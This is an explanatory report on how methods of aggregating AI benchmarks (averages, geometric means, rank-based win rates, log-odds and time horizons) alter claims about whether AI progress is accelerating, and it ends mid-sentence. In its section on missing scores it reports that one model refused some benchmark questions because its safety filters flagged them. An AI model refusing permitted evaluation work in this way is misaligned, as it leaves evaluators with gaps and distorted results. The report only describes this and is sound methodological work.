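# How the method of combining benchmarks changes conclusions about the pace of AI progress

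## What does it take to say that AI progress is speeding up or slowing down?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. The score is usually the share of tasks a model gets right. In *FrontierMath*, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced a typical benchmark, made up of hundreds of original problems in advanced mathematics. A model that solves a third of them scores 33%.

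Developers publish benchmark scores for nearly every model they release, so a natural way to judge the pace of AI progress is to plot those scores against release dates. Some of these graphs level off, some climb steadily, and some curve upward. They often cover much the same models, but they use different tests and different scales on the vertical axis.

Whether AI progress is speeding up or slowing down matters in practice because forecasters extrapolate measured rates of progress and company safety policies use them to set thresholds. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates such rates to project AI capabilities three years ahead. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a doubling of the pace crosses a risk threshold if automated AI research plausibly accounts for much of the doubling. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola,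 Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common rate-of-progress threshold for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

### Why one benchmark is not enough

A benchmark score measures how well one model did on one set of tasks, but people who quote it usually care about a broader ability, such as skill in mathematics. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the same thing as capabilities. Psychologists faced this problem earlier, with tests of traits such as personality. They call it construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure.

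The gap between score and skill undermines claims about speed more than it undermines rankings. A pupil who gets six marks out of ten is probably better at maths than one who gets four. But Gregory Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that it would be absurd to call the first pupil 50% better.

Even a valid benchmark is useful only for a short time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, explains that bad and extremely bad models both score 0%, while good and extremely good models both score 100%. The benchmark separates only the models in between, and models now pass through that range quickly. For example, Ho and colleagues say that GPT and GPT-2, two early language models from OpenAI, would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable. They add that OpenAI's later o1 and o3 would probably both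 score near the top on WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense language puzzles.

Benchmark scores can rise quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the best result on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, at about 60% of the human baseline in 2024 and close to 100% in 2025. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can find its way through unfamiliar environments, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 99.9% for the new model, so the two models' scores span nearly the whole range.

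The same announcement also shows what happens to a benchmark after that. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, six recent models from three companies all score between 92.6 and 96.0%. Judged by this test alone, they seem about equally good. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, the same six models score between 19.1 and 57.9%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash comes second on GPQA Diamond and last on Terminal-Bench.

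Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so close to its maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found that 29 of the 60 language-model benchmarks they examined were saturated, with higher rates among older benchmarks. Developers respond with harder benchmarks, which also saturate, leaving short, overlapping series of scores from different tests.

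Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 they would have had if every model had taken every test. The share was this low even after they dropped every model with three results or fewer. Two models released several years apart may have no informative test in common.

Tracking AI progress over a long period requires combining benchmarks into an aggregate, or index, which gives each model one number computed from its results on several benchmarks or many tasks. The simplest aggregate is an average. Others include statistical models that estimate the ability of AI models and the difficulty of tests together, ratings based on head-to-head wins, and conversions of test results into the length of task that a model can finish. Each method measures progress on a different scale.

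### The frontier and its trend

Most claims about pace concern the frontier, meaning the best result that any model released up to a given date has achieved. This excludes models that developers made small and cheap on purpose, so their lower scores don't count as a decline. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4o mini after GPT-4o, and Ho and colleagues estimate its capability at 1.66 on their scale, compared with 1.77 for GPT-4o.

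A trend is a line or curve that an analyst fits to the frontier over time, and its slope is the rate of progress. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). Progress speeds up if the slope grows and slows down if it shrinks, so a trend can be very steep without progress speeding up. Detecting a change of pace requires comparing at least two stretches of the trend, such as the gain in 2024 and the gain in 2025.

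Saying whether AI progress is speeding up or slowing down requires a unit of progress. Percentage points work poorly near 0% and 100%, where scores have little room left to move, so log-odds are a common substitute. If a model succeeds with probability p, its odds are p / (1 − p), the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A 50% chance of success has log-odds of 0, a 73% chance about 1, an 88% chance about 2, and a 27% chance about −1.

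Log-odds have no floor or ceiling, and they give much more weight to small gains near the ends of the percentage scale. A rise from 98 to 99% is about as large in log-odds as a rise from 50 to 67%, because both roughly double the odds. This doesn't establish whether the two rises are equal amounts of progress.

### Four models, two benchmarks

A small invented example shows how much hangs on the unit. Suppose that a developer releases four models, one a year, and that their abilities in log-odds units are −2, 0, 2 and 4. All four take an easy benchmark of difficulty −1 and a hard benchmark of difficulty 3. Difficulty here means the ability at which a model scores 50%. The expected score of a model with ability a on a benchmark of difficulty d is

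score = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

Ho and colleagues fit this curve to real benchmarks, but they let each benchmark have its own slope, which sets how sharply scores rise with ability. For simplicity, both slopes here are 1. For the oldest model on the easy benchmark, d − a is −1 − (−2) = 1, so the score is 1 / (1 + 2.718), or about 27%. On the hard benchmark, d − a is 5 and the score is under 1%.

The last column of the table shows each model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a human if the model has a 50% chance of completing it. Suppose the oldest model has a horizon of 4 minutes and the horizon grows exponentially with ability, by a factor of about 2.72 per unit. The horizon then grows by a factor of about 7.4 each year.

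| Year of release | Ability (log-odds) | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Average of the two | Time horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 27% | 1% | 14% | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 73% | 5% | 39% | 30 |
| 3 | 2 | 95% | 27% | 61% | 218 |
| 4 | 4 | 99% | 73% | 86% | 1,614 |

The easy benchmark's yearly gains are 46, 22 and 4 percentage points, which looks like a plateau. The hard benchmark has the same gains in reverse order, which looks like an acceleration. The average of the two rises by 25, 22 and 25 points, which is nearly a straight line. It is nearly straight because the two difficulties happen to lie equally far on either side of 1, the middle of the range of abilities, so the easy benchmark flattens as the hard one steepens. Ability in log-odds rises by exactly 2 a year. The horizon grows by 26 minutes, then 189, then 1,395, so a graph in minutes would show three points near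 the bottom and a fourth far above them.

All the columns are accurate and describe the same models. Someone could report that AI progress was stalling by publishing only the easy scores, or that it was accelerating sharply by publishing only the horizons.

Such pairs of easy and hard benchmarks exist. When FrontierMath came out in November 2024, leading models solved less than 2% of its problems but scored above 90% on earlier maths tests, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmark FrontierMath exposes the relativity of measuring artificial intelligence*. A hard benchmark can also become an easy one. On the hardest part of FrontierMath, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. About a year later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, according to OpenAI.

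The exponential link between ability and horizon is fairly realistic too. Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with time horizons that other researchers had measured, and found that the logarithm of the horizon rises roughly in a straight line with estimated capability (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Their formula is horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58), where C is capability. At the measured growth of 0.55 units a year, the horizon multiplies by about 7.6 each year, doubling roughly every four months. The same trend is therefore a straight line in capability units and a steep exponential in working time. Lewis similarly says that the two best-known graphs of AI progress, Epoch AI's capability index and the time horizons of the evaluation group METR, are essentially one picture with a transformed vertical axis.

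### Order and distance

The models are in the same order in every column of the table. Only the distances between them differ. The step from the third model to the fourth is larger than the step from the first to the second in some columns and smaller in others.

Measurement theory distinguishes ordinal scales from interval scales. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the values has meaning. Places in a race are ordinal, since the runner who came second may have lost by a hundredth of a second or by a minute. On an interval scale, equal differences represent equal amounts of the thing measured. Temperature in degrees Celsius is an example. The rise from 20 to 30 degrees is half the rise from 100 to 120, and it is still half in Fahrenheit, where the two rises are 18 and 36 degrees.

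A rescaling replaces a measure with a function of it that keeps the order but may change the distances. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is a rescaling that only changes the size of the unit and moves the zero, so comparisons between two differences come out the same. AI indexes are rescaled in this way too, without affecting any claim that progress is speeding up. Epoch AI at first put GPT-5 at about 2.7 on its capability scale and later at 150, as Lewis notes, because it had changed the convention for setting the scale.

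Converting log-odds to percentages or minutes stretches some parts of the scale more than others. If a measure of AI capability is only ordinal, any rescaling that preserves order is as legitimate as the original, so the gain in 2025 can be larger than the gain in 2024 on one scale but not on another. A claim of acceleration compares differences, so it requires an interval scale, or at least an argument that the measure is close to one. People disagree about whether AI capability has such a scale.

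In the example, both benchmarks have the same slope, so one more unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by 2.72 on both the easy test and the hard one. This makes log-odds an interval scale for the chance of answering benchmark questions correctly. Treating them as an interval scale for skill in mathematics or programming requires a further argument.

### Why the curvature depends on the scale

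A short piece of calculus covers all these cases. Let y(t) be some measure of the frontier at time t. Its first derivative y′ is the rate of progress, and its second derivative y″ is positive when progress on that measure speeds up and negative when it slows down. Now rescale the measure with a smooth, rising function f, so that the new measure is z = f(y). By the chain rule the new rate is

z′ = f′(y) · y′

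and differentiating once more gives

z″ = f′(y) · y″ + f″(y) · (y′)²

Since f is rising, f′(y) is positive, so the new rate z′ always has the same sign as the old one. If the frontier rose on one scale, it rose on all of them. The curvature z″ has two terms. The first carries over the curvature of the original measure. The second is the curvature of f multiplied by the square of the rate of progress, so it has more effect when the frontier moves faster. When f is a straight line, as in the conversion of Celsius to Fahrenheit, f″ is zero and the second term drops out. For any other f, the sign of z″ can depend on f.

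In the four-model example, y is ability, y′ is 2 and y″ is 0. Only the second term is left, so whether the result speeds up or slows down depends on which way f bends. The curve that turns ability into a score bends upward below 50% and downward above it. Three of the four models score above 50% on the easy benchmark, which produces the plateau, and three score below 50% on the hard one, where progress therefore appears to accelerate. The exponential that turns ability into a horizon in minutes bends upward everywhere, so the horizon accelerates whenever ability rises steadily.

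The second term can also outweigh a real change of pace in the original measure. For a benchmark of slope 1 with a frontier score of p, the ratio f″ / f′ equals 1 − 2p, which is −0.8 at a score of 90%. If ability is rising by 2 units a year, the second term then outweighs any acceleration of ability below 0.8 × 2², or 3.2 units per year per year. The score curve would keep flattening unless ability growth were on course to rise from 2 units a year to more than 5 within a year.

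The time horizon distorts progress in the opposite direction. Suppose the four models had abilities of −2, 0, 1.5 and 2.5, so that the yearly gains shrink from 2 to 1.5 to 1. The horizons would be 4, 30, 132 and 360 minutes, with gains of 26, 103 and 228. Progress measured in minutes has sped up, even though it has slowed in log-odds. This is one reason why people who work with time horizons usually plot them on a logarithmic axis, which is itself a choice of f, and ask whether the doubling time is getting shorter. In this example it is getting longer.

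A smooth rescaling can remove or reverse a gradual change in the pace of progress, but not an abrupt one. If y′ jumps upward on a particular date, z′ also jumps upward on that date, because z′ is y′ multiplied by a positive number that does not jump. In practice, frontier models arrive weeks or months apart and their scores are noisy, so an abrupt change can be hard to distinguish from a gradual one. The argument also assumes that f is smooth, which may not hold where an aggregate passes from one set of tests to a harder one.

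## What happens to a trend when benchmark scores are averaged?

The simplest way to combine benchmarks is to average them. If a model scores s₁, s₂, …, s_K on K benchmarks, and the benchmarks have weights w₁, w₂, …, w_K that add up to 1, the weighted arithmetic mean is

A = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

A rises from one model to the next by the weighted sum of the gains on each benchmark. A benchmark whose scores aren't changing adds nothing, whether the models have reached its ceiling or can't yet solve any of it. How fast A rises therefore depends on how many benchmarks happen to be near the current frontier in difficulty.

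In the example of four models and two benchmarks, the average rose by 25, 22 and 25 points in successive years. Adding a second easy benchmark, as difficult as the existing easy one, changes the gains to 32, 22 and 18 points, which looks like a slowdown. Adding a second hard benchmark instead changes them to 18, 22 and 32.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that runs its own tests of AI models, publishes a widely quoted average called the Intelligence Index. Version 5 came out on 27 October 2026. The firm's methodology page describes a small revision from November, version 5.0.1, with nine components in four equally weighted categories:

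| Category | Component | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Long business projects | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business software | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks on a computer's command line | 10% |
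| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research workflows | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Research-level physics | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Factual knowledge, and not guessing | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Expert-level questions in many fields | 10% |

Components with the same weight can contribute different amounts to the gap between two models' overall scores. When version 5 came out, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 32. Terminal-Bench-Science accounts for 6.9 points of that gap, because the two models scored 59% and 13% on it. FrontierCode has the same weight but accounts for 2.7 points, because they scored 46% and 28%.

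AA-Briefcase has a further hidden weight, which comes from how its result is rescaled. The result is an Elo-style rating, a score inferred mainly from pairwise wins and losses. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000 to get a number between 0 and 1, so a gain of 100 rating points adds 0.75 points to the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double that effect.

### The geometric mean

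The geometric mean multiplies the scores together and takes the K-th root:

G = (s₁ × s₂ × … × s_K)^(1/K)

The logarithm of the geometric mean, G, is the average of the logarithms of the scores, so equal proportional gains count equally. A rise from 1% to 2% on one benchmark raises G by the same factor as a rise from 40% to 80%. The benchmarks with the lowest scores therefore have the most influence on G per percentage point, and a single score of zero makes G zero.

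For the four invented models, the geometric means are 4, 19, 51 and 85%. The yearly gains of 14, 32 and 35 points look like an acceleration, although the arithmetic mean of the same scores is nearly a straight line. On a logarithmic axis, growth in the geometric mean seems to slow down, because the mean rises by a factor of 4.4, then 2.7, then 1.7.

The two means can also rank models differently. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka lists category scores of 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7 for Mistral Large 4 on version 5 of the Intelligence Index. Their arithmetic mean is about 26 and their geometric mean is 23.7. A hypothetical model that scored 25 in every category would average 25 by either method, so it would rank below Mistral Large 4 on the arithmetic mean and above it on the geometric mean, which penalises uneven scores.

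The computer scientists Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, recommended the geometric mean for normalised results, which are results divided by those of a reference system. Their point also applies to AI scores. Suppose that model A scores 10% and 80% on two benchmarks and model B scores 20% and 40%. With A as the reference, A's ratios are 1 and 1, and B's are 2 and 0.5, so B has the higher arithmetic mean, 1.25 to 1. With B as the reference, A has the higher arithmetic mean, also 1.25 to 1. The geometric mean is 1 for both models, whichever is the reference.

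The geometric mean is consistent because changing the reference divides every model's G by the same number, which only shifts the trend up or down on a logarithmic axis. But consistency doesn't make it a good measure of pace. The arithmetic mean of raw scores is the chance that a model solves a task picked at random from a benchmark that was itself picked at random according to the weights. The geometric mean has no such plain meaning, and it is most sensitive to tests that models have barely begun to solve, where a few lucky answers can double a score.

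### Guessing floors and human baselines

A model that guesses at random on a multiple-choice test with four options gets about 25%. Analysts can correct for this by subtracting the guessing rate g and stretching what is left. They can also put human performance h at 1:

corrected score = (s − g) / (1 − g)

human-normalised score = (s − g) / (h − g)

Both conversions are linear, so they can't turn steady progress on a single benchmark into acceleration, but they can do so in an average because they change the benchmarks' weights. Suppose that in the four-model example people score 90% on the easy benchmark and 40% on the hard one, and that guessing earns nothing on either. Each point on the hard benchmark then counts 2.25 times as much as a point on the easy one. The human-normalised average rises by 31, 40 and 60 points, so the trend that was nearly straight now accelerates.

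Subtracting a floor has a much larger effect on a geometric mean. With a guessing rate of 25%, scores of 26% and 30% become 1.3% and 6.7%. The correction increases the ratio of the better model's score to the other's from 1.15 to 5.

### Ranks and win rates

Ranks avoid the question of units. If N models take a benchmark, the best gets rank 1 and the worst rank N, and a model's mean rank is the average over all benchmarks. Its mean win rate is the average share of the other models that it beats. If there are no ties, these are the same measure in two forms:

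mean win rate = (N − mean rank) / (N − 1)

Averaging models' ranks instead of their scores gives every benchmark equal influence, however small the margins between models. The six models in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra were within 3.4 points of one another on GPQA Diamond and spread over 38.8 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0. In an arithmetic mean of the scores with equal weights, Terminal-Bench would have about 11 times the influence of GPQA Diamond. Using ranks removes this imbalance, although a few lucky answers could reorder the models on GPQA Diamond.

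A model's rank on an index may mean little. Artificial Analysis has indexes for particular professions, and it weights the capabilities in each by how often they appear in that field's work. Its comparison table ranks GPT-6.1 Sol seventh on the strategy and operations index, but the models in second to seventh place all have a rounded score of 58. The same model ranks third on the finance index.

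Averaging ranks is equivalent to holding an election in which the benchmarks are voters and the models are candidates. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count, and its well-known weakness is that adding a candidate can reverse the order of two others, even if no voter changes their mind about those two. Suppose that model A beats model B on three of five benchmarks. If they are the only models, A's mean win rate is 60% and B's is 40%. Now add model C, which is worse than B on all five benchmarks but better than A on the two that A lost. A stays at 60%, but B rises to 70% and takes the lead.

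Better voting rules can't remove the problem entirely. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, no rule for combining rankings can meet four reasonable conditions at once: it must work for any set of rankings, respect unanimous preferences, give no single voter all the power, and order any two candidates without regard to a third.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) applied this theorem to AI benchmarks that combine many tasks. They measured how much the tasks disagreed about the order of the models, and how much the overall ranking moved after changes that should not matter, such as adding other models. Benchmarks with more diverse tasks had less stable rankings. This is a problem for tracking general capability, which seems to require diverse tasks.

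Ranks are a particularly poor measure of the pace of progress. The best model's win rate is always close to 100%, so it can't show progress at the frontier. Counting the best model's place from the bottom doesn't help, because the count rises with every release. *Four frontier launches in eight days* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes how four companies released six models in July 2026, with scores between 51 and 59 on the Intelligence Index. Claude Fable 5 stayed on top with its June score of 60, so its place from the bottom rose by six although the top score hadn't changed.

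Lewis gives an extreme case in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, in which every other developer gives up while Anthropic holds a far stronger model. The top rank rises by one if Anthropic simply releases that model on 1 January 2027, but by about a hundred over the same period if it releases a hundred small upgrades first, even though the final model is the same.

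Release patterns have changed. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led its capability index for roughly a year after March 2023, and that the longest lead since then lasted a little over three months. Shorter leads could mean faster progress or just more developers releasing models in smaller steps, and ranks don't distinguish between the two.

### Missing scores

All of these aggregates require a score for every model on every test, but Ho and colleagues had only about a fifth of the possible scores. Averaging whatever scores exist can badly distort the trend. Suppose the first two models in the four-model example have scores only on the easy benchmark and the last two only on the hard one, as often happens when developers move on to newer tests. The averages are then 27, 73, 27 and 73%, so steady progress looks like a rise, a collapse and a recovery. Counting missing scores as zero penalises models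 that few people have tested, and dropping incomplete models may leave almost none. Epoch AI's index can compare models that share no benchmarks, but only by using a statistical model.

Scores are also not missing at random when developers choose which ones to publish. Suppose a developer runs ten equally hard tests, and chance and specialisation scatter the scores with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best three scores will average about 5 points above the mean of all ten. If developers always select to the same degree, this raises the whole trend without changing its slope. If they become more selective over time, the trend steepens without any improvement in the models.

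Independent testing removes that choice but can still leave gaps in a model's results. Claude Fable 5 refused some test questions because its safety filters flagged them. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, evaluators could count a refusal as a failure or give the question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis used Opus 4.8 for roughly 8% of the tasks in its index. At the time, Fable 5 scored 64.9 and Opus 4.8 scored 61.4. If Opus 4.8 did about as well on those tasks as on the rest, counting them as failures would have lowered Fable 5's score by nearly 5 points, more than its 3.5-point lead.

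### When the tests change

An index with fixed tests eventually saturates, so designers drop easy tests and add hard ones. Artificial Analysis has done this often. Version 4.0 of its index, from January 2026, combined ten benchmarks, and by the end of October the company had removed or changed all ten.

VentureBeat reported that the change to version 4.0 cut the top score from 73 to about 50. The change also reversed the order of Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They scored 73 and 70 on version 3.0, according to Aigazine, and 48 and 49 on version 4.0, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google*.

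A smaller revision in June 2026, version 4.1, gave more weight to agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools. The table compares Artificial Analysis's new scores with those that MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) recorded nine days earlier. The earlier score for Claude Fable 5 comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*.

| Model | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 |
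|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 64.9 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.2 | 46 |
| MiniMax M3 | 54.7 | 44 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 44 |

From version 4.0 to version 4.1, the top three models lost about 5 points each, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiniMax M3 lost about 11. These uneven losses change how fast progress appears. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 were released in that order. On version 4.0, the gains from each model to the next are 4.2 and 3.5 points, which looks fairly steady. On version 4.1, they are 10 and 4 points, so the second gain is less than half the first.

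Version 5 widened other gaps. Artificial Analysis reported that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, went from 3 points behind the leader to 12. But it counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although its developer had not yet released the parameters. The best models that people could already download were 26 points behind. The gap between GPT-6.1 Sol's lowest and highest effort settings grew from 10 points to 20.

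Part of the stretching comes from how designers pick hard questions. To make the physics component, Artificial Analysis took 70 questions and removed the 30 that seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scores 72% on the remaining 40. If it also solved the other 30, it would score 84% on the full set. Each additional question solved would add 1.75 times as many percentage points on the hard subset as on the full set.

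Even changing the grader can change the scores. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gave Claude Opus 5's score as 61 points, and it was 63 after Artificial Analysis replaced its grading models and updated one test in August 2026.

A graph that joins published scores from different versions is therefore meaningless. The blogger datamager notes that the top score was 69 in August 2025, when GPT-5 was new, and 61 after GPT-5.6 came out. Re-testing every old model would solve this, but it is expensive, and developers withdraw old models. Globaia, a public dashboard, stopped using the index in November 2026 because version 5 covered only the newest models and could no longer show progress since 2023.

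### Linking old scores to new ones

Statistical offices have the same problem with consumer prices, because shoppers stop buying some products and start buying others. One solution is chain-linking. The office prices the old and new baskets in the same month, measures price changes up to that month with the old basket and later changes with the new one, and multiplies the two together.

For an AI index, a model with scores on both versions can serve as the link:

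linked score = old score × (link model's new score / link model's old score)

GPT-5.2 scored 50 on version 4.0. Converting that score to version 4.1 using Claude Opus 4.8's scores on both versions gives 50 × 56/61.4, or about 46. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores instead gives about 40. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on version 4.1, so its gain over GPT-5.2 is about 14 or 20 points, depending on which model is used for the conversion. Averaging the conversions from many models would hide this disagreement without resolving it, and the errors can accumulate with each new version.

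Artificial Analysis now publishes a separate Progress Index for comparisons over time. Both this index and datamager's replace averaging with item response models, which estimate each test's difficulty and each model's ability together.

Price statistics also show that a consistent chain can miss most of the change. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measured the price of using AI models over 2025 and 2026. The usual method for software, which follows the price of the same product from month to month, gave a fall of 0.10 log points a year, or about 10%. But much of the improvement arrives with new models, which this method ignores. After adjusting for quality with benchmark scores, Zhu found a fall of 0.73 log points, or about 52%.

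Zhu then removed the benchmarks flagged for contamination, whose questions may have leaked into training data. The ranking of the models barely changed, with an agreement of 0.998 between the old and new orders. But the distances between the models shifted, which changed the estimated rate of price change by 0.49 log points a year, equal to two thirds of the original estimate. Zhu concludes that stable rankings, which developers often cite to defend their benchmarks, do not justify economic statistics built on the scores.

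## Does a flat benchmark curve mean that progress has stalled?

A benchmark curve can go flat because models have stopped improving, or because their scores are already close to the highest achievable score. The two cases look the same on a graph, so telling them apart requires knowing that maximum, which is often below 100%.

### Ceilings and floors

On the S-shaped curve from the four-model example, a score of p rises at a rate of p(1 − p) per unit of ability. If ability rises steadily by 2 log-odds units a year, the score rises at a rate of 50 percentage points a year as it passes 50%, 18 as it passes 90%, and 2 as it passes 99%.

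The curve is just as flat at the bottom. At the same steady pace, the frontier takes 2.2 years to go from 0.14% to 10%, another 2.2 to go from 10% to 90%, and another 2.2 to go from 90% to 99.86%. Someone who follows only this benchmark sees scores barely move for more than two years, then rise quickly, then level off.

Scores near zero reveal even less about differences in ability when a test has few questions. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems on 68 mathematical problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none. A system with a 1% chance of solving each problem would solve none about half the time, so the four systems that scored 0% could still differ greatly in ability.

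The same model can score near the bottom of one test and near the top of another. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest part. In October 2026 it also solved seven of ten problems in a test of research mathematics by First Proof (2026), two more than OpenAI's entry had solved in the previous round. Scores on that test could still rise or fall, but each round has only ten problems, all new, so luck or slightly easier problems could explain a difference of two.

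### Faulty questions

Suppose the answer key is wrong for 5% of a benchmark's questions, and models never match the wrong answers. A perfect model then scores 95%. Analysts use log-odds to undo the flattening near the top, but the usual formula assumes a ceiling of 100%. The table shows what happens when ability rises by 1 unit from each model to the next.

| Ability (log-odds) | Correct on sound questions | Recorded score | Log-odds of recorded score | Apparent gain |
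|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 69% | 0.82 | |
| 2 | 88% | 84% | 1.63 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 95% | 90% | 2.25 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 98% | 93% | 2.63 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 99% | 94% | 2.82 | 0.19 |

Progress is perfectly steady, yet the last apparent gain is less than a quarter of the first. If the analyst knows the floor g and the ceiling c, the right formula for a recorded score s is

log-odds = ln((s − g) / (c − s))

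With g at 0 and c at 0.95, this recovers the steps of exactly 1 unit. But when scores are near the ceiling, a small error in the assumed ceiling changes the ability estimate a lot. A recorded score of 93% corresponds to an ability of 2.6 if the ceiling is 100%, 3.8 if it is 95%, and 4.5 if it is 94%. An analyst who sets the ceiling too low will find an acceleration that didn't happen.

Real benchmarks have errors on this scale and larger. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran 12 models on 5,406 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), the answer key was wrong for 63 of the 69 disputed questions, or about 1.2% of all the questions tested. The true share may be higher, since undisputed questions can have wrong keys too.

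FrontierMath was much worse. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems by May 2026, and that Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid. In June, Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

Coding benchmarks have a similar problem when their automatic checks are faulty. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that, on SWE-bench Verified, many of the tasks models kept failing had checks that rejected working solutions. Faulty checks alone can make scores on such a benchmark level off.

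### Saturated or stagnant

Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturated benchmarks from stagnated ones. The top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable on both, but on stagnated benchmarks they are still well below the ceiling. Stagnation can come from a weakness that all current models share, or from a noisy or badly built test. A new kind of model may end it.

To measure saturation, the researchers take the gap between the best and the fifth-best score on a benchmark and divide it by the gap's standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference. If the result is R, the saturation index is

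S = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the five models are tied and approaches 0 as their scores move apart. The researchers call saturation high at 0.7 or above, which means a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors. They applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks, drawn mainly from AI companies' technical reports and highly cited papers. Of these, 29 reached 0.7, and they are the saturated benchmarks mentioned in the first section of this report.

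However, the index doesn't depend on how far the scores are from the real ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the top score as a stand-in for the ceiling, and they acknowledge that models can also cluster at a low level. In an extreme case, FrontierMath Erdős, which has 68 problems, a best score of 3% and a fifth-best score of 0%, would have an index of about 0.78. It would therefore count as highly saturated even though the best AI solved only two problems. Some of the 29 benchmarks may likewise have stagnated rather than saturated.

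The count of 29 also depends on how the researchers calculated chance error. Very large tests have tiny standard errors, so they treated a test with n questions as if it had only √n. When they used the full n instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, but the order of the benchmarks hardly changed (rank correlation 0.92). The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

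A benchmark's age and size predicted saturation most consistently. Of benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were highly saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, although this difference by itself was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because of how the index is calculated, since more questions reduce the standard error and so lower the index. Tests written by experts were also less saturated than crowdsourced tests of similar age.

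Several common safeguards made no measurable difference:

- Private tests were as saturated as public ones, although the sample had only four private tests.
- Tests with open-ended answers did no better than multiple-choice tests.
- Tests with varied questions did no better than those that filled in a template.

Multilingual tests seemed more durable than English-only ones, but they were younger, with an average age of 33 months compared with 49. Highly cited benchmarks were more saturated, but the link was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for age.

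The figure for young benchmarks matters most for judging the pace of progress. If about two in five can't separate the leading models within two years of release, then benchmark curves often flatten, and a flat curve is weak evidence of a slowdown.

### Two reported plateaus

In November 2024, several news outlets reported that leading AI companies were getting disappointing gains from training larger models on more data. These reports covered only one way of improving models, and OpenAI had just begun to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Many commentators nevertheless concluded that AI progress had stalled.

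Ho and colleagues' capability estimates suggest that the reports could have been right about the older method but misleading about the frontier. GPT-4.5, a very large model without this kind of reasoning, came out in February 2025 and scored 2.09 on their scale. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released two months earlier, scored 2.28 at its high setting. Its successor o3 scored 2.51, and GPT-5 scored 2.65.

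Ho and colleagues also extended the trend as it stood in September 2024 and compared the forecast with what followed. The forecast was slightly too low. They had deliberately chosen a pessimistic starting point, just before reasoning models spread, but if progress had stalled, the forecast would still have been too high.

GPT-5 revived the talk of a plateau in August 2025. Many people found it less impressive as a successor to GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been as a successor to GPT-3. Ho and colleagues estimated all three models using a longer run of data, and found that the later step was possibly twice as large:

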